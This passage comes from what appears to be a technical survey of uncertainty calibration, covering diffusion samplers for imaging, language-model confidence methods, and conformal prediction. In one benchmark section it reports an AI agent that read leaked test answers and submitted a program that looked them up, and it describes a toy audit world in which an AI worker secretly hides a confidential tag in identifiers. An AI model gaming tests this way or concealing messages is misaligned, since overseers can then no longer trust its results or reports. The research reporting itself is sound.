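DDNM did as well as this test can measure, because with only 50 samples per image the estimated standard deviation is noisy, and even an exact sampler would have an expected value of about 1.03. Raj and Esha's coverage curves give the same ranking, with DDNM and RePaint close to the diagonal and DDRM clearly overconfident. DDRM's samples also varied the least from cell to cell, so DDRM was less precise than it appeared.

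DDRM's coverage is 80% here and 0.0% on photographs partly because the two tests check different things. The calorimeter test checks a single number, the energy in the square, so a spread that is 20% too narrow lowers coverage by only a few points. In the photograph test, the same error across thousands of pixels would have reduced coverage to almost zero. The problems also differ in that the calorimeter's known cells have exact values, whereas every pixel of a photograph is blurred and noisy. For a radiologist interested in the brightness of one patch of tissue, a test of that patch is more relevant than a test of the whole image.

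The main limitation is that Raj and Esha drew the true images from the same diffusion model that they used as the prior. This is the right design for checking the steering, because any miscalibration must come from the sampler. But the model was trained on simulations, and real collisions may differ from the ones it generates. The good result shows that some ways of steering preserve the spread when filling in missing cells, but not that the intervals would be calibrated for a real detector.

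### Separating missing information from noise

A single map of how much the samples vary mixes uncertainty from several causes. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (Guo, Deng and Grover, 2026) divides this uncertainty when the forward model is linear, meaning that the measurement is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus noise. Any image is then the sum of a visible part, which affects the measurement, and an invisible part, which doesn't. In MRI, the recorded frequency lines make up the visible part, and the skipped lines make up the invisible part.

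Once the visible part is fixed, the measurement says nothing more about the invisible part. The variance of the invisible part given the measurement y therefore splits in two:

Var(invisible | y) = average of Var(invisible | visible) + variance of E[invisible | visible]

Both the average and the outer variance are taken over the visible parts that are plausible given y. The first term is the intrinsic ambiguity, which remains even when the visible part is known exactly. Only recording different lines can reduce it. The second term comes from not knowing the visible part exactly, and a less noisy scan or better inference can reduce it.

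Guo and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate the invisible part of an image from the visible part, using knee scans with a quarter of the frequency data. As they added noise to the measurements, the total spread grew, but the intrinsic ambiguity necessarily stayed the same because they computed it from the noise-free visible part. Separating this ambiguity from the effect of noise could help a radiologist decide whether to repeat a scan or record more lines, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether the spread in the knee scans was calibrated.

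They did run such a test on electroencephalography, which infers brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. Their simulated head had 60 electrodes and 4,699 possible sources, so nearly all of the activity pattern was invisible to the electrodes. They compared two models that differed only in how they generated the invisible part. One used a diffusion model and the other a variational autoencoder, which generates data by decoding random numbers. The two models' average reconstructions were almost equally accurate, with correlations to the true activity of 0.698 and 0.693.

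Guo and colleagues then gave each model the true visible part of 450 test cases and ranked the total energy of the true invisible part among the samples. The diffusion model's samples had too much energy, and the autoencoder's had too little. A map of the autoencoder's spread looked suspiciously uniform. The diffusion model's map looked plausible, with more uncertainty deep in the brain, where electrodes are less sensitive, so only the ranks revealed its error. Both models also spread the activity too thinly, while the true activity lay in a few compact patches.

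This is good evidence that neither accuracy nor a plausible uncertainty map establishes calibration. But it comes from one simulated head with artificial activity, and the method needs a linear forward model that is known exactly.

### When the forward model is uncertain

All the experiments so far gave the samplers the correct forward model. In practice, a photographer doesn't know exactly how the camera shook, and a scanner's calibration has errors. The usual approach is to estimate the blur or the detector's response once and then treat the estimate as exact.

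Suppose a detector multiplies a brightness of 10 by a gain that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A method that fixes the gain at 1 and has no strong prior reports a standard deviation of 0.1. The actual error has a standard deviation of 0.51, nearly all of it from the gain, so the method's 90% intervals contain the true brightness only about 25% of the time.

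Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, average over the uncertain settings instead. If ψ stands for the blur or gain, the probability of the measurement becomes

p(y | x) = average of p(y | x, ψ) over the plausible values of ψ

They approximate this average with a bell curve whose variance combines the ordinary noise with the changes that errors in ψ would cause for each image. The sampler then puts less weight on mismatches that a slightly different blur could explain and keeps full weight on the rest. Existing samplers can use this formula without retraining, but it requires a mean and a covariance for the uncertain settings, which can come from repeated calibration measurements.

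The approach improved reconstruction in six applications, including MRI, computed tomography and ultrasound. For photographs blurred by camera motion, it reduced the typical squared error by 51–92% compared with samplers that assumed an average blur. Assuming more noise everywhere worked less well. With one sampler, that method reached an accuracy of 23.4 dB at best, against 26.6 dB for the approach. In the main comparison, the approach also improved scores that reward both accuracy and a realistic spread.

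Better scores of this kind do not establish calibration. Shangguan and Goyal keep each sampler's steering method, and their error bounds exclude the errors that method introduces. A sampler that narrows the spread of its samples could therefore remain overconfident even with a perfect description of the blur. The result also depends on the stated uncertainty in the settings, which may be too small if the calibration data come from a new scanner that then ages.

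### When the forward model is a neural network

The same kind of inference can help explain what a neural network has learned. A network that classifies images turns each input into a series of internal states, the lists of numbers computed by its successive layers. Many inputs can share one internal state, because a layer may discard details such as the background. In this case the forward model is the network itself, the observation is the internal state, and the hidden content is the input. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, used a conditional flow to generate varied inputs for a given state. (Fitting a density to the states themselves is a different technique, which serves to screen for unfamiliar inputs.)

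Computing the state involves no measurement noise, so a correct spread is entirely intrinsic ambiguity. If the samples for one state show the same organ against different backgrounds, the layer has kept the organ and discarded at least some of the background. But a feature that appears in every sample hasn't necessarily been kept by the layer. Suppose every scan from one hospital has a metal marker in the corner, and the hospital can be identified from the image sharpness encoded in the state. A correct flow would draw the marker in every sample, even if the layer had discarded all of that corner, because the spread depends on patterns in the training data as well as on what the layer keeps.

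An overconfident flow makes the layer appear to retain details it has discarded, and a flow with too much spread hides details the layer has kept. Either error could mislead an auditor checking whether a diagnostic network has access to the hospital marker.

There are two ways to test the samples. The simpler one feeds each sample back into the network and checks that it produces the original state. A sample that fails this check is not a valid reconstruction. But a flow that stored a single scan for each state would pass, so the check doesn't measure whether the samples vary enough.

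The second is a coverage test, which is easier to run here than in medical imaging. Any held-out input can serve as the truth, and running the network on it gives the network's state exactly, so there is no forward-model error. The tester can rank the true input among the samples by the brightness of the corner where the marker appears, or compare the share of samples that contain the marker with the share of true inputs that do. As with other calibration tests, the held-out inputs should come from the hospitals where the network will be used.

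It is unclear whether anyone has run this coverage test on inputs reconstructed from internal states. The imaging experiments above did not, because their forward models were blurs, masks and electrodes. The division by Guo and colleagues does not apply directly either, because a neural network is not linear. Without such a test, we can only hypothesize that the layer retains a feature that appears in every sample. An auditor can check this more directly by removing the marker from a real scan and seeing whether the internal state changes.

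## Language models and the probability of their answers

When the hidden content is the answer to a question, a language model can return an answer and the exact probability it assigns to that particular string of words. But people usually want the probability that the claim is true.

### The probability of a wording

For a question x and an answer made of tokens s₁ to s_N, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities:

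p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(s_N | s₁, …, s_N₋₁, x)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, as it did in the translation systems that preferred empty outputs. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer has a probability of 12% and a 40-token answer has a probability of 1.5%, even if both make the same claim.

A common remedy is length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that it has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose an answer about a drug has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one token, the dose, with a probability of 0.3. The averaged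 score corresponds to 0.93 per token, which is higher than the 0.90 of an answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9.

Paraphrases cause a different problem because they split an answer's probability among several strings. Suppose a model can word the right answer in three ways, each with a probability of 0.2, and the wrong answer in one way, with a probability of 0.3. The most probable string is wrong, even though the right answer has a total probability of 0.6.

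*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example in which rewording the prompt changes the most probable phrase. With one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With another prompt containing the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The total probability for urgent care is 0.60 with either prompt.

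Even this total is the probability that the model will call a patient urgent, and the share of such patients who are actually urgent may differ. Dixon therefore treats the grouped probabilities as a measurement that needs calibrating on held-out cases. In his example, calibration changes the 0.60 to 0.51. He tested the approach with two models on financial text and simulated cases, and it outperformed the numerical confidence that the same models printed. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the results little, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

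### From an answer to a probability of being correct

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question. A single token, such as A or B, stands for the whole answer, so the token's probability is also the probability of the answer's meaning. This works only for the listed options, and the model will still spread its probability over them if they are all wrong.

A developer can ask a model to assess its own free-form answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method for this, called P(True), in 2022. The model generates several answers, and the developer then gives it a second prompt that contains them all, followed by the most probable one and the question of whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false. The probability of the token "a" is the estimate that the answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues also included up to 20 solved examples in this prompt, so their version needs some questions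 with known answers.

A simpler option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises mixed evidence. Work from 2023 found that, for models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Work from 2024 found that stated confidence tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty.

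The last approach is to ask the same question many times and count how many answers agree. This requires no access to token probabilities, but the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If three possible answer tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the most likely one comes up 60% of the time at temperature 1, where the model samples from its own probabilities. It comes up 78% of the time at 0.5 and almost every time near 0. Agreement at a low temperature therefore shows very little about the model's uncertainty.

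### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues turned agreement into a score by measuring entropy over meanings instead of strings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probability P(c) of each group c, and compute −Σ P(c) log P(c).

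If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can serve as P(c). Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and would reach its maximum of 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

The score is also 0 if all ten answers make the same false claim. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They state that it does not help with errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contain a common misconception.

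Ten samples are also too few for a precise estimate. If the true agreement rate is 60%, the standard error is 15 percentage points. A model that gives its main answer 90% of the time will produce ten identical answers in 35% of trials, so a score of 0 cannot distinguish 90% agreement from 99%.

Grouping the answers also requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster's digital service was launched. Some answers gave the exact date and others only the year. The method put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although they did not conflict.

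They tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

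| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, with length normalisation | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

These models are now several generations old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may differ today. AUROC also measures only how well the confidence scores rank answers. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that any of these methods is calibrated.

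Later tests found that consistent errors were a serious limitation. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers in which models had at least 0.95 confidence. More than 68% of the confident errors persisted across ten new samples, and agreement among samples had an AUROC of just 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. This is a hard test for agreement, because selecting confident answers removes most cases where samples would disagree. But users are also least likely to question confident errors. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, but still ranked many pairs wrongly.

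*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a medical case study, models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Disagreement between answers can be a sign that an answer is arbitrary, but agreement is weak evidence that a confident answer is right.

### What training does to calibration

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts the next token. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

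Early studies, including Kadavath et al. (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), reported that pretrained models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits the GPT-4 report with finding that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether base models are also calibrated over meanings. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was correct. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

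Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models make more errors, but their samples also disagree more. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The proposed explanation is that correcting miscalibration lowers the training loss. Suppose that on questions where a model gives one meaning a probability of 70%, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning, so that the total becomes 60%, would reduce the average loss by 0.02 nats per question. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should make such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They do not prove that pretraining makes every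 such adjustment, and they call the overall mechanism a conjecture.

To make the adjustment, the model must change the probability of its very first token, so it needs information about how its answers will be distributed before it has written any of them. The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easy for the add-ons to learn also had lower calibration errors.

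Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to be calibrated. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A in 60% of its samples and B in 40% is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives A is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward. But its samples all agree, so its apparent confidence is 100%.

A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model fits this account. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers. The comparison covers only one family of models. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but it does not predict how much calibration should worsen.

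Reasoning step by step also disrupted calibration, even in base models, which became underconfident on mathematics problems. For example, if 70% of a model's attempts at each problem reach the right result and the errors are scattered, the most common result is nearly always right, even though only 70% of the samples agree on it. That 70% is too low for the majority answer but correct for a single attempt, so anyone who reports such a number has to state which of the two it describes.

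More recent studies agree that reinforcement learning often causes overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found expected calibration errors above 0.3 in every model tested on mathematics, mainly because the models were overconfident. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made this worse. The base models studied by Nakkiran and colleagues were underconfident when reasoning, but the two results need not conflict, since a model can assign high confidence to each of several answers that disagree. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that training methods that reward calibration help, but that earlier methods of this kind leave models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

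Confidence can still be useful after post-training. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best confidence signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early, and reinforcement learning gave the best signal for choosing among finished attempts. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs, gave the most useful confidence before reasoning began. With reinforcement learning, weighting the attempts by a confidence score that accounts for position in the reasoning beat a simple majority vote by 6.1 percentage points.

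The conversation format also affects a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), who found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This particularly matters for P(True), because asking a model about its own answer in the same conversation may raise the estimate.

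### Why a calibrated model may still state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a model that predicts text well can be expected to sometimes produce false statements, even under ideal conditions. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose a model learns from a large sample of true statements about birthdays. The missing mass is the probability that one more statement from the same source would be a fact missing from the sample. Statisticians can estimate it from the share of the sample made up of facts that occur only once.

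Suppose the missing mass is 20%, meaning that 20% of the statements the source produces are not in the training data. A calibrated model must then also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. The training data do not show which unseen birthdays are true. With 365 equally plausible dates per person, only one unseen statement in 365 is correct, so about 19.9% of the model's statements about birthdays are false.

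*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, sets out the assumptions behind the result:

- True statements are rare among the plausible statements that the training data do not contain.
- Given the training data, each unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. A weaker version lets these probabilities differ by a limited factor.
- A similar regularity holds for how often the source produces each statement. Without this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training set, and for a large enough set the bound becomes empty.

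Under these assumptions, the rate of false statements roughly equals the missing mass. The second assumption fails for facts that follow a rule. A model that can add does not have to treat every possible total as equally likely, even for a sum it has never seen.

The main dispute is over what "calibrated" means. In this theorem, it means that the model produces statements about as often as the source of its training text does. A person who asks for a birthday instead wants a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, which a model could provide by assigning 1/365 to every date. A program could then reply "I don't know" whenever no answer is probable enough. The system would state few false birthdays, but its replies would no longer match the text the model learned from.

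The result therefore limits a model that has to imitate its source, but it doesn't show that an assistant must give false answers. It also gives no reason to prefer miscalibrated models, since they can produce even more falsehoods.

Scoring methods discourage models from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that language-model training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data had none. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* recounts, they also point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a one in 365 chance of being right therefore has a slightly higher expected score than saying "I don't know", so developers who optimise for the benchmark will favour models that guess.

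### A test with exact probabilities

Calibration tests on real questions can only compare probabilities with outcomes, because nobody knows the correct probability for a single case. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing worlds whose rules they knew completely. A program draws a case, works out the outcome from all the facts, and writes a short memo that leaves some of them out. The correct probability given the memo is the share of cases with a positive outcome among all cases that match the memo's facts, with each case weighted by how common it is.

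One of the worlds is a safety audit. An AI worker gives each report a 16-letter identifier, and half the time it secretly replaces one letter with a confidential one, the tag. The auditor knows only that the tag is one of m letters. If the letter in the critical position is outside that range, the worker cannot have hidden the tag there. If it is inside, that letter had a probability of 1/m with hiding and 1/26 without it, so the probability that the worker hid the tag is

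(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

This is 87% with a range of four letters. The memo does not include the critical position, so the model has to learn it from examples.

The other two worlds concern whether scientific papers are accepted and whether companies default. In both, a score depends on eight factors, such as the strength of the evidence or the burden of debt, and on a random adjustment that appears in no memo. All memos also contain irrelevant details, such as the number of pages.

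The researchers showed 25 example memos and their outcomes to 16 models, then asked the models for probabilities on 900 new cases per world. They scored each answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct probability, which is zero for a perfect answer. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the score for ignoring the memo and always answering with the overall frequency of the positive outcome. This score is calculated from the entropies that Dai and colleagues publish.

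| World | Positive outcomes | Lowest possible error rate | Score for always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper accepted | 24.1% | 9.1% | 0.36 |
| Tag hidden in identifier | 50% | 7.4% | 0.47 |
| Company defaults | 21.1% | 10.8% | 0.30 |

Eight of the models were generative models, which wrote a probability as text. The other eight were decision models, a newer type that returns the probability of an outcome directly. A generative model was the most accurate in every world, GPT-5.6 Terra for papers and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the other two. The decision models were mostly much cheaper, and they produced 10 of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. Dai and colleagues do not claim that the differences between models are statistically significant.

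They also varied the number of examples for two of the models. In the paper-acceptance world, the score of the decision model Jev improved from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna's probabilities were worse than stating the base rate, which scores 0.36, or about 0.37 if the rate is estimated from the same examples. The effect of examples on Luna varied a lot between worlds and repetitions, and in the company world they helped both models.

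A model can score badly because it learned the wrong rule, exaggerated its certainty, or both. Even an ideal reasoner would not score zero, because twenty-five examples are too few to work out how eight factors combine. The memos also follow fixed templates, which are much simpler than a real medical record or financial report.

A further experiment shows why the exact probabilities are useful. Dai and colleagues asked an AI agent to write programs that predict the outcomes, and in some runs they left the test answers where the agent could read them. One of its programs for company defaults looked up the answers and scored 100%. Judged against the correct probabilities, its decisions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the 97.5% for the best possible rule, because the outcomes it copied were partly due to chance.

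### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single probability for the whole text doesn't show which are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the model's new answers varied. This detected false claims better than asking the model directly, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

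*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on over 50,000 items. Each item had exactly one correct long answer, so that a program could mark it. The tasks included multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner.

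Confidence was a poor guide to which items within an answer were right or wrong, and many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7. It worked considerably better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. Confidence may therefore be good enough for deciding which part of an answer to check, but not for finding the wrong number in it.

Part of the weakness may come from the scoring, which compares items by position. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter moves by one place, and about three-quarters of them count as wrong even if the model converted each one correctly. Amit and colleagues found that aligning the answers differently changed the results for some tasks.

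Errors also made later errors more likely. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. Differences in difficulty between answers don't fully explain this pattern, because when the researchers added errors to earlier letters in the DNA task and had the models continue, the next letter was less likely to be right. A probability computed for a late item takes the earlier text as given, so it doesn't include the chance that the earlier text is wrong.

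Models that reason step by step answered more accurately than otherwise identical models, but their confidence was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In relative terms, accuracy improved by 78.2% and expected calibration error by 60.8%, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. These results are compatible because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be calibrated without ranking the answers at all. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy accounted for the better calibration, and reasoning had no significant separate effect.

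Amit and colleagues found that scores based on token probabilities were better than stated confidence for both calibration and ranking. This seems to contradict the 2023 finding in favour of stated confidence, but they rescaled the scores before measuring calibration, which can remove much of the overconfidence in raw token probabilities. Their tasks were also very different from ordinary questions, so it is unclear which approach is better for a long medical answer, for example.

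### Which models reveal token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as a Llama, Qwen or Mistral model, can compute the probability of every token. Commercial providers decide whether to return these probabilities.

Access to a model's token probabilities can change during its lifetime. GPT-4 did not return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published in June 2024. A method that depends on these probabilities may stop working, or become possible, when a provider changes its service. Methods based on stated confidence or on agreement among samples work with any model, and Dai and colleagues asked all their generative models for a written number.

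Even with full access to a reasoning model's token probabilities, it is easy to misread them. Suppose 60% of the model's reasoning attempts lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and at the end of each attempt the model assigns 99% probability to the answer it has reached. The 99% is the probability of that answer given that particular reasoning. The model's probability of A given only the question is about 60%, and estimating it requires repeating the whole attempt many times.

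## How to correct uncertainty that fails the test

A developer whose model fails a calibration test can either correct its output or retrain it. Rescaling and conformal prediction leave the model as it is and need only held-out cases with known answers. A coverage regularizer needs access to the training process and a model that computes densities. Importance weighting needs no known answers, but someone must be able to compute the probability of the data given the hidden parameters. (Averaging an ensemble, which raised coverage in the experiments on flows, needs several training runs.)

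### Rescaling

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities a model gives its answers. It divides the log-odds of every stated probability p by a single number, the temperature T:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/T) × log(p / (1 − p))

The developer divides the log-odds of each stated probability by a constant T, chosen to give the best log score on held-out answers. Suppose answers with a stated probability of 90% are right 75% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so T = 2 corrects them. The same T turns 99% into 91% and 60% into 55%, which may not match how often those answers are right. Dividing by T leaves 50% unchanged, so correcting a stated 50% requires adding a constant to the log-odds as well. Neither change affects the ranking of answers, so a wrong answer with a high stated probability still ranks above a correct answer with a lower one.

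Dixon fitted a more flexible version to language-model probabilities for three possible states, using 240 simulated cases whose exact probabilities he knew. The correction raised the correlation between the entropy of the model's phrase probabilities and the entropy of the exact posterior from almost zero to 0.74.

For continuous values, the equivalent is quantile recalibration. The developer records, for each held-out case, the share of the model's samples that lie below the truth. For the earlier model that reports a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, the truth falls below the 5th percentile in 12% of cases and below the 0.9th percentile in 5%. The corrected 90% interval therefore runs from the model's 0.9th percentile to its 99.1st. Locating such extreme percentiles takes several hundred samples per case.

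Delaunoy describes the same correction for credible regions, which is to find the level at which the measured coverage is 90% and report the region at that level instead. For the model above, that is the 98.1% region. With unlimited held-out cases, the average coverage would be exactly 90%, but with a limited number this is not guaranteed.

Rescaling cannot correct errors that cancel between groups. If a model's 90% regions contain the truth for 95% of patients in nine-tenths of the population but only 45% in the remaining tenth, they miss the truth for more than half of the smaller group. Average coverage is still exactly 90%, so rescaling based on that average would change nothing.

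### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also sets the size of a region from held-out cases, but it allows for how few there are. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Train the model on other data.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly a candidate value fits the model's output, and compute it for the true value in each of the 99 cases.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
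4. For a new case, report every candidate value whose score is at or below the threshold.

The reasoning is the same as for rank histograms. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable, then the score of its true value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90%, and when it is, the region contains the true value. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong.

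For n cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99% target therefore needs at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest score.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 held-out cases, about 6% of calibration sets would produce regions whose true coverage is below 85%. The standard deviation of the coverage is three percentage points with 99 cases and one point with 999.

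### Scores for flows

A flow computes the density of any candidate value, so the density is a natural score. *JAPAN* (English and Lippert, 2025) includes every value whose log-density is above a low percentile of the held-out log-densities. With 99 held-out cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 10th smallest log-density. *CONTRA* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2026) instead passes the candidate through the flow and uses its distance from the centre of the inner bell curve as the score.

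English and Lippert compared these scores with several others over 25 random splits of the data. The table shows four of the methods on an artificial two-dimensional spiral and on a river-flow problem with four outputs. Sizes can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Coverage, spiral | Area, spiral | Coverage, river flow | Volume, river flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAPAN: density | 90% | 11.7 | 91% | 24 |
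| PCP: balls around samples | 89% | 14.3 | 91% | 112 |
| CONTRA: distance from centre | 91% | 25.2 | 89% | 59 |
| RCP: no flow | 90% | 26.4 | 90% | 4,939 |

All four methods come close to the target coverage, but on the river-flow problem the largest regions have about 200 times the volume of the smallest. Conformal prediction would reach 90% coverage even with a model that had learned nothing, because it would make the regions large enough. CONTRA does poorly on the spiral because the flow has to bend a round bell curve into a thin coil, and some points near the centre end up in the empty gaps between the arms.

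### Scores for image samplers

*CUTE-MRI* divides the error by the sampling spread. For a quantity w, *CUTE-MRI* (2025) uses the score

|w − average of the samples| / standard deviation of the samples

The interval for a new scan is the average plus or minus the threshold times the standard deviation, so it is wider where the samples disagree more.

If DDRM's errors in the calorimeter experiment followed a bell curve, the threshold would be about 2.12, compared with 1.645 for a calibrated sampler, so its 90% intervals would become 29% wider. Subtracting the average bias first would lower the threshold to 2.04.

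*CUTE-MRI* uses the width of the interval to decide when to stop a scan. Scans with a small stated spread stop early, but some of them have a small spread only because the sampler is overconfident. The guarantee applies to the stopped scans only if the calibration scans went through the same stopping rule.

*QUTCC* (2025), which predicts percentiles for each pixel instead of drawing samples, reports shorter intervals than earlier methods of this kind with the same guarantee. But if each pixel of a 102,400-pixel image has a 90% interval, about 10,240 pixels will fall outside theirs on average, and these may include the lesion. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) argues that such intervals don't directly measure how errors affect the task the image is for. It builds intervals for the task's result, such as a classifier's output. It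 also builds them for the similarity between the reconstruction and the true image, which is unknown, so it uses posterior samples instead.

### Scores for sampled answers

For an open-ended question, a program can sample several answers, group them by meaning and score each group as one minus its share of the samples. The prediction set contains the groups that score below the threshold. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) states the guarantee that this set contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. The paper instead computes its score from the model's internal states, which may help with errors that the model repeats in every sample.

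The guarantee requires an acceptable answer among the samples. If the model never produces one for 15% of questions, no selection from its samples can cover more than 85% of questions. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the usual score is undefined for such questions. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) gives them the maximum score of 1. If 5 of 99 calibration questions have no acceptable sampled answer, the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, still comes from a question with a matching answer. If 15 have none, the threshold is 1, and the program returns every sampled answer but still misses the target.

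*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that the true answer is among the samples. It also warns that looser definitions of an acceptable answer can let in incomplete or misleading ones. One alternative it describes is letting the model abstain and limiting the probability that it answers and is wrong. Users could easily mistake this limit for the error rate among the answers given. If the limit is 5% and the model answers only one question in ten, half of its answers could be wrong.

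Dixon tested conformal sets built from phrase probabilities instead of sampled answers. Each set contained probability distributions over the three states and counted as correct if it included the exact distribution. After calibration on 100 cases, the 90% sets were correct for 94 of 100 new cases with one model and 90 of 100 with the other. With so few cases, such results vary by about four points by chance, so both are consistent with the 90% target.

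### Groups that the average hides

Conformal prediction also doesn't change the model with 95% coverage in one group and 45% in the other, because its average coverage is already correct. It can even create such differences. Suppose a flow's posteriors are correct bell curves, half with a standard deviation of 1 and half with 3. The wide ones have lower densities, so a single density threshold cuts off more of their probability. If the threshold gives 90% coverage on average, it gives 96% for the narrow posteriors and 84% for the wide ones. The uncorrected 90% regions would have had 90% coverage for both.

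*A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) states that scores with the same threshold for every input fail to reach the right coverage for individual inputs, even with unlimited data.

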